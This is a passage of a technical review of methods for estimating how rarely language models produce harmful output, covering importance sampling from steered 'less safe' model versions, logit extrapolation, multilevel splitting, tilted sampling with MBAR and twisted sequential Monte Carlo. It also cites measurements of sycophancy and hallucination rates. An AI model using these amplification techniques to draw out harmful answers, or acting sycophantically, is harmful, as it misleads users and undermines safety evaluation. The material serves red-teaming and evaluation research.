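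The 2023 paper contains only preliminary experiments, but it offers a useful way to check for too few particles. The average logarithm of the estimate of P(C) is never above the true logarithm. If this average keeps rising as the evaluator adds particles, the earlier runs used too few.

Loula and colleagues tested the approach on four tasks with ten particles. Adding weights to grammar masking raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% but made no significant difference when the model had to state a planning goal. The full method also includes a resampling step and slower checks, such as executing a partly written program.

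| Task | Score without resampling | Score with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.618 | 0.620 |

On three of the tasks, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as importance sampling while using a tenth as many particles. These were ordinary tasks, where the model already tends to write valid output. A schema that forbids refusals makes the weights far more uneven, and none of these experiments measured the probability of a rare output.

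Resampling can make the estimate of harm worse. In the two-branch example, suppose the harmful lists are long, so that resampling happens soon after the brace. Of 1,000 particles, about 900 are heading for a harmful answer, each with a weight of 0.001, and resampling keeps about ten of them. The resampled particles approximate the exact conditional distribution, as intended, but the relative error of P(H and C) rises from 1% to about 32%. Resampling helps when the harmful answers have high weights, but hurts when masking has led the model to harmful answers it would otherwise rarely have written.

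The surviving particles also no longer follow q, so estimating q(H) still requires a run of ordinary masked draws. Because particles may share most of their text, the evaluator should estimate the error by repeating the whole procedure rather than treating the particles as independent. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes this loss of diversity and restores some of it by randomly rewriting parts of the particles.

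### When checking every token is too slow

Calculating a valid mass normally means checking the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every step. That is practical for a grammar but not for a rule that requires running a program. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, estimate the valid mass from a few checks instead. The software draws a token from the unmasked model and checks only that one. If the token breaks the rule, the software removes it and draws again until it finds a valid token, which it adds to the text. It then continues in the same way until it finds a valid token once more, purely to improve the estimate. The estimated valid mass is

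(1 − ψ)/(n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds.

For example, if the valid tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and a single forbidden token has 0.4, the estimate is 1 with probability 0.36, 0.5 with probability 0.24, and 0.3 with probability 0.4. Its mean is exactly 0.6. Multiplying such estimates along a completion gives an unbiased estimate of W, so the averages for P(C) and P(H and C) remain unbiased but are somewhat noisier.

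The method typically checked only two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, it was as accurate as full masking and took 0.13 seconds per answer instead of 6.91. Combined with sequential Monte Carlo and five particles, it raised the share of answers that matched a JSON schema from 78.1% to 90.3% and the time per example from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds. Masking alone fell short of 100% because the software could detect some schema violations only once the document was complete. In a harm estimate, those failed documents would stay in the total with a weight of zero.

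## Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Estimating P(H), the probability of harm in free text, requires a proposal that produces harmful answers often and in every format. A constrained decoder cannot do this. A natural choice is a version of the same model that refuses less. Weighting its harmful completions by p(x)/r(x), as before, estimates P(H) for the original model, known in the literature as the target.

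### What makes a good proposal

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful completions, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal P(H), so a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal would require already knowing which completions are harmful and how likely each one is.

Real proposals fall short by producing too little harm or by producing it in the wrong proportions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two. With n draws, the square of the relative standard error is

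[1 − r(H) + D] / [n · r(H)]

where r(H) is the probability of harm under the proposal. D is the chi-squared divergence between the target's mix of harmful completions and the proposal's. It is zero when the proportions match.

Suppose the target can give only two harmful answers, A and B. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Target | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
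| Probability of B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Probability of harm | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |
| Draws for a relative error of 10% | 1 million | 100 | 1,200 |

Proposal 2 produces harmful completions almost twice as often as proposal 1 but needs twelve times as many draws, because it rarely produces answer A, which makes up 80% of the target's harm. In 20 draws from proposal 2, there is a 36% chance that A never appears, in which case the estimate would be about a fifth of the true value.

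### Mixing with the target and switching back

Angell and colleagues make a less safe version of the target model by altering its internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. A strength setting controls how far the less safe version's behaviour moves from the target's. A high strength makes harmful answers common but can also change which ones appear, so two more settings bring the less safe version closer to the target.

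Mixing averages the next-token probabilities of the two models. If u is the less safe version and α is the target's share, the proposal gives each token a probability of

(1 − α) · u(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + α · p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The proposal gives each token at least α times the probability the target gives it. It can therefore produce any completion the target can, and no single token contributes a factor above 1/α to the weight. These factors multiply across the completion, so with α at 0.9, the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach about 38,000.

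An evaluator can limit the weight much more tightly by mixing whole completions instead of tokens. Before each draw, the software picks the target with probability α and the less safe version otherwise. The probability of a completion under this proposal is (1 − α) · u(x) + α · p(x), so its weight cannot exceed 1/α at any length. For rare harm, the evaluator needs at most about 1/α times as many draws as with plain sampling, however badly the less safe version matches the target.

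Switching samples the first few tokens from the less safe version and the rest from the target model. After the switch, each token has the same probability under the sampling method as under the target, so later tokens don't change the weight. This should work well for models whose safety training mostly affects the opening words, as Qi and colleagues found for Llama-2 and Gemma.

Suppose the target opens with "Sure" with probability 0.001, and the less safe version does so with probability 0.5. After that opening, the target gives a harmful answer 60% of the time, and its answers with any other opening are never harmful. If the software switches back to the target after one token, each answer that opens with "Sure" has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 150 of 500 draws will be harmful, and the estimate is 150 × 0.002/500 = 0.0006, which equals the true value of 0.001 × 0.6. The relative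 error is about 7%. Plain sampling would need roughly 360,000 draws to match that error.

### Choosing the settings by cross-entropy

The cross-entropy method selects the strength, the target's share and the switching point together. It looks for the settings that bring the proposal closest to the ideal one, as measured by the KL divergence. This amounts to finding the proposal that gives the highest average log probability to the target's harmful answers. The procedure is:

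1. Draw k pilot completions, choosing the settings at random for each.
2. Judge every completion to get its harm label, y (1 or 0).
3. Calculate a weight W for each completion, equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the pilot.
4. For each candidate group of settings φ, compute the score −(1/k) · Σ W · y · log r_φ(x), where r_φ is the proposal with those settings.
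5. Keep the settings with the lowest score.

The fourth step needs no new completions, only the probabilities of the pilot completions under each candidate. In the example with answers A and B, the scores (divided by P(H)) are 1.19 for proposal 1 and 2.43 for proposal 2. The method therefore picks proposal 1, although a search for the highest rate of harm would pick proposal 2.

Angell and colleagues ran the pilot on 10% of their requests and used the best-scoring settings for all of them. Using the same proposal for every request saves computation, but that proposal may suit some requests poorly. The pilot also has to contain harmful completions, since otherwise every score is zero. Yang and colleagues point out that finding such examples can itself be a rare-event problem.

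### Results with steered proposals

Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain sampling on the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five models described earlier. They took 1,000 draws per request from the chosen proposal and used 10,000 plain draws as the reference. Importance sampling generally agreed with the reference, and overall it matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 draws. At that probability, 500 plain draws have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

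On every model, choosing the proposal with the cross-entropy method gave a lower mean squared error than the alternatives with other steering strengths.

The team also tested two faults that appear in answers to harmless questions. It tested sycophancy with prompts that stated an opinion and asked the model to agree, and hallucination with questions about things that do not exist, such as the mating habits of a tree-dwelling octopus. It used 20 prompts for each fault and ran them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the fault and for coherence, and an answer counted only if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was the rarer fault in both models.

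These savings are in the number of draws, not in computation. Each weighted draw needs token probabilities from both the target and the proposal, and the pilot adds further draws.

### How far to trust the estimates

The method requires access to the model's weights, so the developer of a commercial model could use it, but an outside evaluator with only API access could not. Angell and colleagues tested only fairly small models in single exchanges, without a separate reasoning stage. They derive extensions to reasoning models and longer conversations but do not test them.

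The reference estimates in their comparison are also noisy. The team left out requests whose reference estimate was zero, which would remove about 37% of requests with a true probability of one in 10,000. The remaining requests would have an average reference estimate of about 1.6 in 10,000, which is 58% too high. The agreement is therefore good evidence for probabilities of one in 1,000 and above, but weaker evidence near one in 10,000.

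Some estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far too small to check by counting harmful answers. An estimate this small could mean that Phi-4 almost never answers harmfully, or that the proposal's harmful answers were unlike any that Phi-4 would write.

The method gave worse results in an independent test by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026). For *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, they ran it on Llama-3.1-8B to compare it with their own method. They used 1,024 draws and averaged the estimates over five runs.

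| Type of request | Harm rate from 10,000 plain draws | Average importance-sampling estimate | Error | Harmful share of the proposal's draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 2.3% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 1.9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.4% |

This is probably because the proposals were less harmful than the target for two types of request and hardly more harmful otherwise (last column). Plain sampling with the same 5,120 draws would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. The test is therefore weak evidence about importance sampling with a good proposal, but it shows that the search for one can fail. An evaluator should compare the proposal's harm rate with that of a small plain sample before relying on the weights.

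A proposal can also give inaccurate estimates when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues set up the method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produced very toxic text, and the average estimate was within 3.2% of the reference. They then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same draws. The probability of text above the new threshold was 0.00029, but the estimate was 0.00012, which is 58% too low. The proposal had mostly produced the most toxic stories and few of the milder ones that now counted. An evaluator who lowers the judge's cut-off should therefore choose a new proposal. The same problem arises for P(H and C) if nearly all of the proposal's harmful answers are in prose.

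### Training a proposal for rarer events

Yang and colleagues train the proposal, which avoids the need for harmful examples. They train it to raise a stand-in score that tends to be higher when the event occurs, and a penalty keeps it close to the target. When the weights become too uneven, the software strengthens the penalty.

Most of their events were simple, such as whether a certain token appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens, which made precise reference estimates possible. At each step of an ordinary draw, the model computes the probability that the token comes next. Adding these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, so every draw contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. For the rarest events on GPT-2 with 50-token outputs, which had probabilities near one in a billion, the reference estimates had a relative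 standard error of 0.74%.

For 60 events on GPT-2 with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates using 128 draws from the trained proposal were typically within a factor of 15 of the reference. Plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

Training a proposal is worthwhile only for very rare events. The team used 38,400 completions to train one for a single token. In tests that required three tokens in a set order, the method took more than twice as much computation as plain sampling, including training, when the event had a probability of one in 10,000. At about one in a million, it took one thirty-fifth as much. There is also no obvious score to stand in for harm. A token's average log probability works well when the event is that token's appearance, but whether an answer gives usable dangerous advice depends on the answer's meaning.

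### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Logit path extrapolation measures harm where it is common and projects the trend to the target, without weighting any draws. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, interpolate between the target and a less safe version. They combine the models' logits, the raw scores that software converts into next-token probabilities:

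combined logits = α · target logits + (1 − α) · less safe logits

At α = 1 this is the target, and at α = 0 it is the less safe version. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the target and 0.1 in the less safe version has a probability of about 0.01 at α = 0.5, before rescaling. Angell and colleagues average the probabilities themselves, which would give the token about 0.05.

The procedure for one prompt is:

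1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the less safe version in steps of 0.05, taking ten draws at each step, until at least half are harmful.
2. Go back towards the target, taking up to 100 draws at each step, until a step produces no harmful answers.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the harm rate, using the points where the rate is below 50%.
4. Read off the value of the line at α = 1.

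For example, suppose that 100 draws at each of α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give 32, 8 and 2 harmful answers, respectively. The rate falls by a factor of four for each 0.1 increase in α, so the line reaches 0.02/4³, or about 0.0003, at α = 1. Two more harmful answers at α = 0.7 would raise the estimate fivefold, to about 0.0016.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B with HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful prompts. They kept prompts that produced no harmful answer in 100 draws and divided them by whether 100,000 draws produced at least one. They measured how well each method's estimates separated the two groups by AUROC, the chance that a random prompt from the harmful group gets a higher estimate than a random prompt from the other group. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Extrapolation matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer draws and beat importance sampling.

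AUROC measures only the ranking of prompts. If every estimate were 1,000 times too high, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but any amplification factor calculated from those estimates would be 1,000 times too low. The reference groups are also imperfect, since a prompt with a harm probability of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being placed in the harmless group. For importance sampling, Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe version, without the mixing, switching and choice of settings that Angell and colleagues use, so the test does not compare extrapolation with the full method.

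The straight line is an observation about this model and these prompts, not a mathematical result. A reader's comment on the post gives a case where it would fail. Suppose the target calls users "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Near the less safe version, the line reflects only the rate of "numbskull", so it predicts insults at about one in a million, when the true rate is eleven times that.

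### Bias and variance on the same draws

Importance sampling is unbiased if the support condition holds, but its variance can be enormous. Extrapolation usually has lower variance because it does not depend on a few large weights. Its bias depends on how far the true curve departs from a straight line, and drawing more samples does not remove this bias.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared the two approaches on the same draws in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. The path ran from the trained model back through an earlier version and past it to where insecure code was common. They obtained 41 reference rates by direct counting.

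Their version of extrapolation needs only one judged batch of 1,024 draws. The harm rate is a sum of the probabilities of harmful completions, so the slope of its logarithm has a simple form:

slope of log harm rate = average, over harmful draws, of the slope of log p(x)

Both slopes are with respect to position on the path, and software can calculate the right-hand side from token probabilities. Reichherzer and colleagues compared this single-batch method with a line through four points on 32 of the reference rates, using the same number of judged draws. The typical error was a factor of 1.35 for the single batch and 2.11 for the line. The second figure tests the estimates themselves, which AUROC does not.

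On short pieces of code, where the flaw took a single form, importance sampling with cross-entropy selection was the most accurate method. It was typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed about four times as many judged draws. For longer functions, which could fail in several ways, the results depended on coverage, the share of the target's failures whose exact program also appeared in the amplified draws. The table gives four of the twelve results as ratios of the estimate to the direct count, so 1 means they match.

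| Coverage | Rate by direct count | Extrapolation | Importance sampling, same draws | Importance sampling, cross-entropy selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00012 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 12% | 0.00008 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 90% | 0.0039 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 99% | 0.029 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

At zero coverage, the importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low. Its 95% interval, from 0.008 to 0.02 of the direct count, did not reflect the error because resampling the draws cannot account for failures that are not among them. In the 12% row, every failure in the direct count came from a program that loaded data safely but mishandled an error, which the test also marked as a failure. The amplified model seldom wrote such programs, and both methods missed most of them.

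The best place to measure also differs between the two methods. Extrapolation works best before harm becomes so common that the curve flattens. When the team moved the measurement one unit further along the path, only 6 of 35 extrapolated estimates stayed within a factor of three of the direct count. With importance sampling, all 35 stayed within that range even when the measurement moved two units. At three units, one importance sampling estimate was 283 times too low, because a single completion that had accounted for 99% of the earlier estimate no longer appeared.

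Coverage is unknown in practice because measuring it requires a large sample of the target's own failures. An evaluator can still calculate both estimates from one batch, as Reichherzer and colleagues do, and treat a large gap between them as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence of good coverage, since both estimates can miss the same kind of failure. These results all come from one model and short code completions, and harmful prose is likely to vary more than insecure code.

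### The weight when both models are constrained

Sampling directly from the masking decoder rarely produces harmful completions if the schema includes a good way to refuse. In that case, an evaluator can mask the model and a less safe version of it with the same grammar, sample from the less safe version, and reweight the samples to estimate q(H).

Write Z(x) for the target's product of valid masses and Zᵤ(x) for the less safe version's. The masked probabilities are p(x)/Z(x) and u(x)/Zᵤ(x), so the weight is

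W(x) = [p(x)/u(x)] · [Zᵤ(x)/Z(x)]

This is the ordinary weight multiplied by the less safe version's valid masses and divided by the target's. The same draws can estimate P(H and C). The numerator is then the target's free-text probability, so the weight is [p(x)/u(x)] · Zᵤ(x).

As an example, take a schema that requires an object with either an "error" field for refusals or a "steps" field. Only answers with "steps" are harmful, and after the field name the two models behave identically and the schema removes nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

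| | Target | Less safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening brace | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| "error" after the brace | 0.7998 | 0.2 |
| "steps" after the brace | 0.0002 | 0.3 |
| Valid mass after the brace | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Product of valid masses | 0.016 | 0.2 |
| Harm in this format, in free text | 0.000004 | 0.12 |
| Harm under masking | 0.00025 | 0.6 |

The ordinary ratio for a harmful answer is 0.000004/0.12, or about 0.000033. Multiplying it by the ratio of valid masses, 0.2/0.016 = 12.5, gives a weight of about 0.00042. In 1,000 draws from the masked less safe version, about 600 are harmful, so the estimate is 600 × 0.00042/1,000 = 0.00025, which matches the target's true harm rate under masking. Leaving out the valid masses would make the estimate 12.5 times too low. The relative error is about 2.6%. Matching that precision with plain draws from the masked target would take about six million completions.

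With the other weight, 0.000033 × 0.2, the same draws give an estimate of 0.000004 for P(H and C). Calculating the amplification factor also requires P(H), which takes a separate run with both models unmasked.

These weights can be far above 1 if the proposal is poor. Mixing limits them well only if the software masks both models before averaging them. Each token's factor then stays below 1/α. If the software averages first, the limit can be much higher. For example, with α at 0.1, the limit at the opening brace would be 181 instead of 10, because the target gives the brace little probability in free text.

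The switch point also needs to be reset. A schema may dictate the first several tokens of an answer, and both masked models give a dictated token a probability of 1. A switch after three tokens could therefore happen before the less safe version has had any effect on the output. The evaluator should rerun the cross-entropy pilot with the mask on.

Logit path extrapolation is simpler to constrain. Masking before or after combining the logits gives the same probabilities, because each model's total probability on valid tokens cancels when the software rescales. The evaluator can apply the grammar to the combined model, count harmful answers at several points and fit the line as before. It is unknown whether the log rate stays linear under a grammar.

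The two-model weight follows from the definitions, but none of the studies described above tested it. Boyd and colleagues masked a single model, and the teams that used less safe versions sampled without a grammar. A first test could use a forced choice or a schema with few valid answers. Software can then add up the exact probabilities of all the harmful answers and compare the total with the weighted estimate.

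## Reaching rare completions in stages

A less safe version of a model can be hard to build, and it may produce the wrong kinds of harm. Several methods from physics and statistics start from the target model instead. They score each completion by how close it is to the rare event, then move from ordinary completions to rare ones through intermediate scores. Each step happens often enough to measure by counting.

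### Multilevel splitting

Write s(x) for the score and L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ for a rising series of levels, where reaching Lₖ is the rare event. A completion that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so the small probability is a product of larger ones:

P(s ≥ Lₖ) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Multilevel splitting estimates one factor at a time:

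1. Draw N completions from the target.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach, and record the factor 0.1. If that score is already past Lₖ, record the share that reach Lₖ and stop.
3. Discard the completions below the level, and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Change each copy at random with a Markov chain that preserves the target's relative probabilities and rejects any change that falls below the level.
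5. Return to step 2. At the end, multiply the factors.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this procedure and applies it to a model's internal activations instead of its text. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

Sampling in stages can require far fewer completions than plain sampling. The estimate of each factor of 0.1 has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, and six of them add up to about 54/N. A relative error of 10% therefore needs N = 5,400 at each stage, or 32,400 completions in total, compared with 100 million plain draws. This assumes that the completions at every stage are independent, but the copies start out identical, so the chain has to change each one several times. With ten attempted changes per copy, the total rises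 to about 275,000, still about 360 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

Errors in the factors also multiply, so if every factor is 5% too high, the final estimate is 34% too high. Parulekar and Liu note that an idealised version of the method is unbiased, but a real chain may stop before the copies have spread out.

### Tilting the distribution

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, replace the hard levels with a gradual preference for high scores. They sample from a tilted distribution,

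p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · s(x)) / G(λ)

where λ sets the strength of the preference and G(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. (The paper puts a minus sign in the exponent, so its λ has the opposite sign.) At λ = 0, this is the target's ordinary distribution. Among completions with the same score, tilting keeps the target's relative probabilities.

As an invented example, suppose the score can only be 0, 1 or 2, and a score of 2 is the rare event. A tilt of "×10" multiplies a completion's probability by 10 for every point of score, before rescaling.

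| Score | Free text | Tilt ×10 | Tilt ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.901 | 0.332 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.090 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.336 |
| G(λ) | 1 | 1.099 | 2.98 |

No decoder can draw from a tilted distribution directly, because the score is known only when the text is complete. The team uses transition path sampling, which physicists developed to study rare changes in molecules. It cuts and regrows a completion repeatedly, like the Markov chain that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use to correct masked completions. Here the model writes each new ending in free text, and the chain accepts the new version with probability

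min(1, exp(λ · [s(new) − s(old)]) · old length/new length)

If the new version is the same length as the current one, it always passes when it scores higher. At a tilt of ×100, it passes 1% of the time when it scores one point lower. The rule includes the lengths because each cut point is more likely to be chosen in a shorter text.

The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the model itself writes the new endings. An evaluator therefore needs only completions and scores, not model weights or token probabilities. Outsiders can use the method as long as the provider lets them continue a partial answer.

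### Combining the tilts with MBAR

The ×100 run in the example produces the rare score about a third of the time. Converting that share back to a free-text probability requires G: 0.336 × 2.98/100² = 0.0001. But G is unknown in practice. It equals the average of exp(λ · s(x)) over free-text draws, and a third of that average comes from completions that appear once in 10,000 draws. Estimating G from free text alone would therefore take enough draws to see those rare completions, which is the original problem.

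The ×10 run helps because it produces the rare score about once in 110 draws, and it also produces plenty of ordinary completions. It overlaps with both of the other runs, so it can link them. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR, does this for any number of runs at once. It treats all the draws as one sample from a mixture and gives each a weight

w(x) = 1 / Σₖ [(nₖ/n) · exp(λₖ · s(x)) / G(λₖ)]

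where nₖ is the number of draws at tilt λₖ and n is the total. The unknown constants must satisfy

G(λⱼ) = (1/n) · Σ w(x) · exp(λⱼ · s(x)), summed over all n draws

Software starts from a guess and repeats the two calculations until the constants stop changing, with G(0) fixed at 1. The evaluator then estimates P(H) by averaging w(x) · y over all the draws, where y is the judge's label. In the example, with equal numbers of draws at the three tilts, completions with a score of 2 each have a weight of 0.00087 and make up 11.5% of the pooled draws, so the product of weight and share is again 0.0001.

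MBAR fails if neighbouring runs overlap too little. *Using Bayes formula to estimate rates of rare events* (Terrier, Marinica and Athènes, 2015) describes the same convergence problem for related methods in molecular simulation. Dorman and colleagues calculate the probability that a draw from one tilt would turn up under the next, and require it to be at least 0.03.

### The TinyStories experiment

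Dorman and colleagues tested the framework on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. It continued the opening "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" for 100 tokens at temperature 1.0. They studied two scores. One was the log probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age that a text requires:

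4.71 · (characters/words) + 0.5 · (words/sentences) − 21.43

An index of 1 corresponds to ages five to six, and an index of 14 to university students. The team capped the index at 15, partly because a few extreme completions made the chains reject nearly every change.

For each score, the team ran chains towards both high and low values. The chains passed through ten tilts of increasing strength, with 40,000 steps at each, so that every tilt began from text already close to what it favoured. This produced about eight million completions. Each step rewrote about 50 tokens on average, for a total of about 400 million. The team compared this with 4.2 million plain draws of 100 tokens each, or about 420 million tokens.

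Plain sampling produced few or no samples in the tails of both distributions, whereas MBAR gave estimates across the whole range. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the method found stories with properties that it estimates occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Finding one such story by plain sampling would take about 10¹⁶ tokens, or about ten months of output from Google's Gemini at the paper's 2025 figure of around 10¹⁵ tokens a month. Nobody can check an estimate that small by counting, so the internal checks are important.

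The team discarded the first 10% of each run, because early samples still depend on the starting text. It then compared parallel chains using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which approaches 1 when the chains agree, and dropped every tilt for which the statistic was 1.1 or higher. About seven million completions remained after these steps.

To compute confidence intervals, the team resampled whole chains 100 times and recalculated the estimates each time. Resampling individual completions would have made the intervals too narrow, because successive versions of a story share much of their text. In the tails, the intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from plain sampling. But there were only about ten chains in each direction, and resampling cannot reveal kinds of text that appear in none of them.

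Dorman and colleagues also compared estimates from the full runs with estimates from the first half of each run. Most changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly their full value. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. That would be accurate enough to distinguish an amplification factor of 10 from one of 1,000, but not from one of 30.

The experiment used hard-to-read stories as a stand-in for unwanted behaviour, because the model was trained on simple text for children. Many of the high-scoring stories were not difficult in any ordinary sense. One had a character called "Trurururu" and repeated "ru" dozens of times, which raised its score because the index counted the repetitions as very long words. A score that counts alarming words could mislead a safety evaluator in the same way, because a long refusal listing a request's dangers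 might score higher than a harmful answer.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Transition path sampling scores finished texts. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a function to predict the outcome from incomplete text. They use its predictions to resample a group of partial answers, as ordinary sequential Monte Carlo uses valid masses.

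The learned function is called a twist and written ψₜ for a text of t tokens. If the rare event is harm, its ideal value is the probability that the target, continuing from that point, will end up with a harmful answer. When the target writes the tokens, each new one multiplies a particle's weight by

ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁

If a new word raises a particle's predicted chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.2, its weight grows 200-fold, and resampling will probably copy the particle many times. At the last token, the judge's label y replaces the prediction. Without resampling, the factors along a completion multiply to ψ₁ · (ψ₂/ψ₁) · … · (y/ψₙ₋₁) = y, so the predictions cancel. A poor twist therefore makes the estimate of P(H) noisier but leaves it unbiased, with or without resampling.

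The sampler can also use the twist to choose tokens. It then draws each next token with probability proportional to p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · ψₜ and adjusts the weights to match.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. They estimated how often it would continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with ten tokens that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one such text by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Ordinary importance sampling, drawing samples from the model itself, generally found none. Resampling with the learned twist eventually gave accurate estimates, but using the twist to choose tokens required orders of magnitude fewer particles. Adding resampling to that second method made no noticeable difference.

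Training took 5,000 updates with 1,000 samples each, or about five million short texts. Plain sampling would have found a handful of toxic texts with less work, but reaching a relative error of 10% would have taken tens of millions of draws.

The paper also gives a way to bound the answer from both sides. As with the earlier estimate of P(C), the average logarithm of the estimate is never above the true logarithm. If the evaluator plants one harmful completion among the particles and keeps it through every resampling, the average is never below the true logarithm. A small gap between the two averages means that the estimate is accurate. However, the planted completion must be a random draw from the target's own harmful completions, so one obtained through a jailbreak does not qualify. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, getting such a draw is as hard as the original problem.

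*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) builds on the twists and proposals of Zhao and colleagues to change models so that unwanted outputs become less likely. The toxicity test remains weak evidence that the technique can measure harm in a current chat model, because ten tokens of a children's story are far simpler than an answer to a dangerous request.

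### Why a yes-or-no label is not enough

All these methods need a score with many possible values. Suppose the only score is the judge's label, 0 or 1, and one completion in a million is harmful. Splitting then has no intermediate levels, so its only factor is P(H) itself. Tilting by a factor of a million would make about half of the tilted distribution harmful, but a chain that starts from a harmless answer can reach a harmful one only by chance, because all harmless answers have the same score.

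Dorman and colleagues warn that biasing directly towards a binary label is ineffective for this reason. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem when training with a strict toxicity threshold, because the twist received no learning signal until a sample passed the threshold. They therefore used the classifier's probability of toxicity instead when comparing training methods.

An evaluator of harm could likewise use the judge's probability of giving a harmful label, or a separate reward model, as the score. The score only has to guide the sampler, and the yes-or-no judge can still label the completions at the end. With splitting, the evaluator multiplies the final product by the harmful share of the last group. This misses harmful completions that score below the last level, so it estimates a lower bound on P(H).

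Even a good score may not help if harm depends on the first few words. In the earlier example, the target opened with "Sure" once in 1,000 answers, and 60% of those answers were harmful. Plain sampling finds a harmful answer about once every 1,700 draws. If a chain starts from a 200-token refusal and cuts at a random token each step, it rewrites the opening only once in 200 steps, so it takes about 330,000 steps to find a harmful answer.

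The pseudocode that Dorman and colleagues published goes further and always keeps the first new token. That hardly matters for a story whose next token is almost certainly "eros", but a chain that began with "I cannot" would never lose the "I". An evaluator should therefore often cut at the very start.

Dorman and colleagues suggest better sources of new endings, including a jailbreak prompt, a fine-tuned model or a model that can fill in the middle of a text, but they have not tested them. With any of these sources, the probabilities no longer cancel, so the acceptance rule requires token probabilities from both the target and the source. When refusals depend on the opening words, it is probably simpler to sample the opening from a less safe version of the target and then switch back to the target. Sampling in stages seems better suited to harm that builds up gradually, such as a story that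 becomes increasingly toxic.

### Running the stages under a constraint

To estimate q(H), the harm rate under token masking, the evaluator starts from a masked completion and generates every new ending with masking. The tilted distribution is now proportional to q(x) · exp(λ · s(x)). The masked probabilities cancel, as the free-text ones did, so the acceptance rule keeps the same form. The evaluator uses ordinary masked draws as the run at λ = 0.

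Estimating P(H | C) requires one more factor because masking still generates the new endings, but the target distribution is now p restricted to valid completions. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight W(x), the product of the valid masses.

| Quantity | New endings come from | Extra factor in the acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|
| P(H) | The target in free text | None |
| q(H) | The target with masking | None |
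| P(H \| C) | The target with masking | W(new)/W(old) |

Confusing the last two rows can cause a large error. In the earlier two-branch example, the harm rate is 0.9 under masking and 0.0099 under exact conditioning, so an evaluator who left the extra factor in while testing a masking decoder would get a result about 91 times too low.

Splitting changes in the same way. To estimate q(H), the evaluator starts with masked draws, regrows them with masking, and rejects any version that scores below the current level. The same correction for length applies. Answers that hit the length cap need a separate score.

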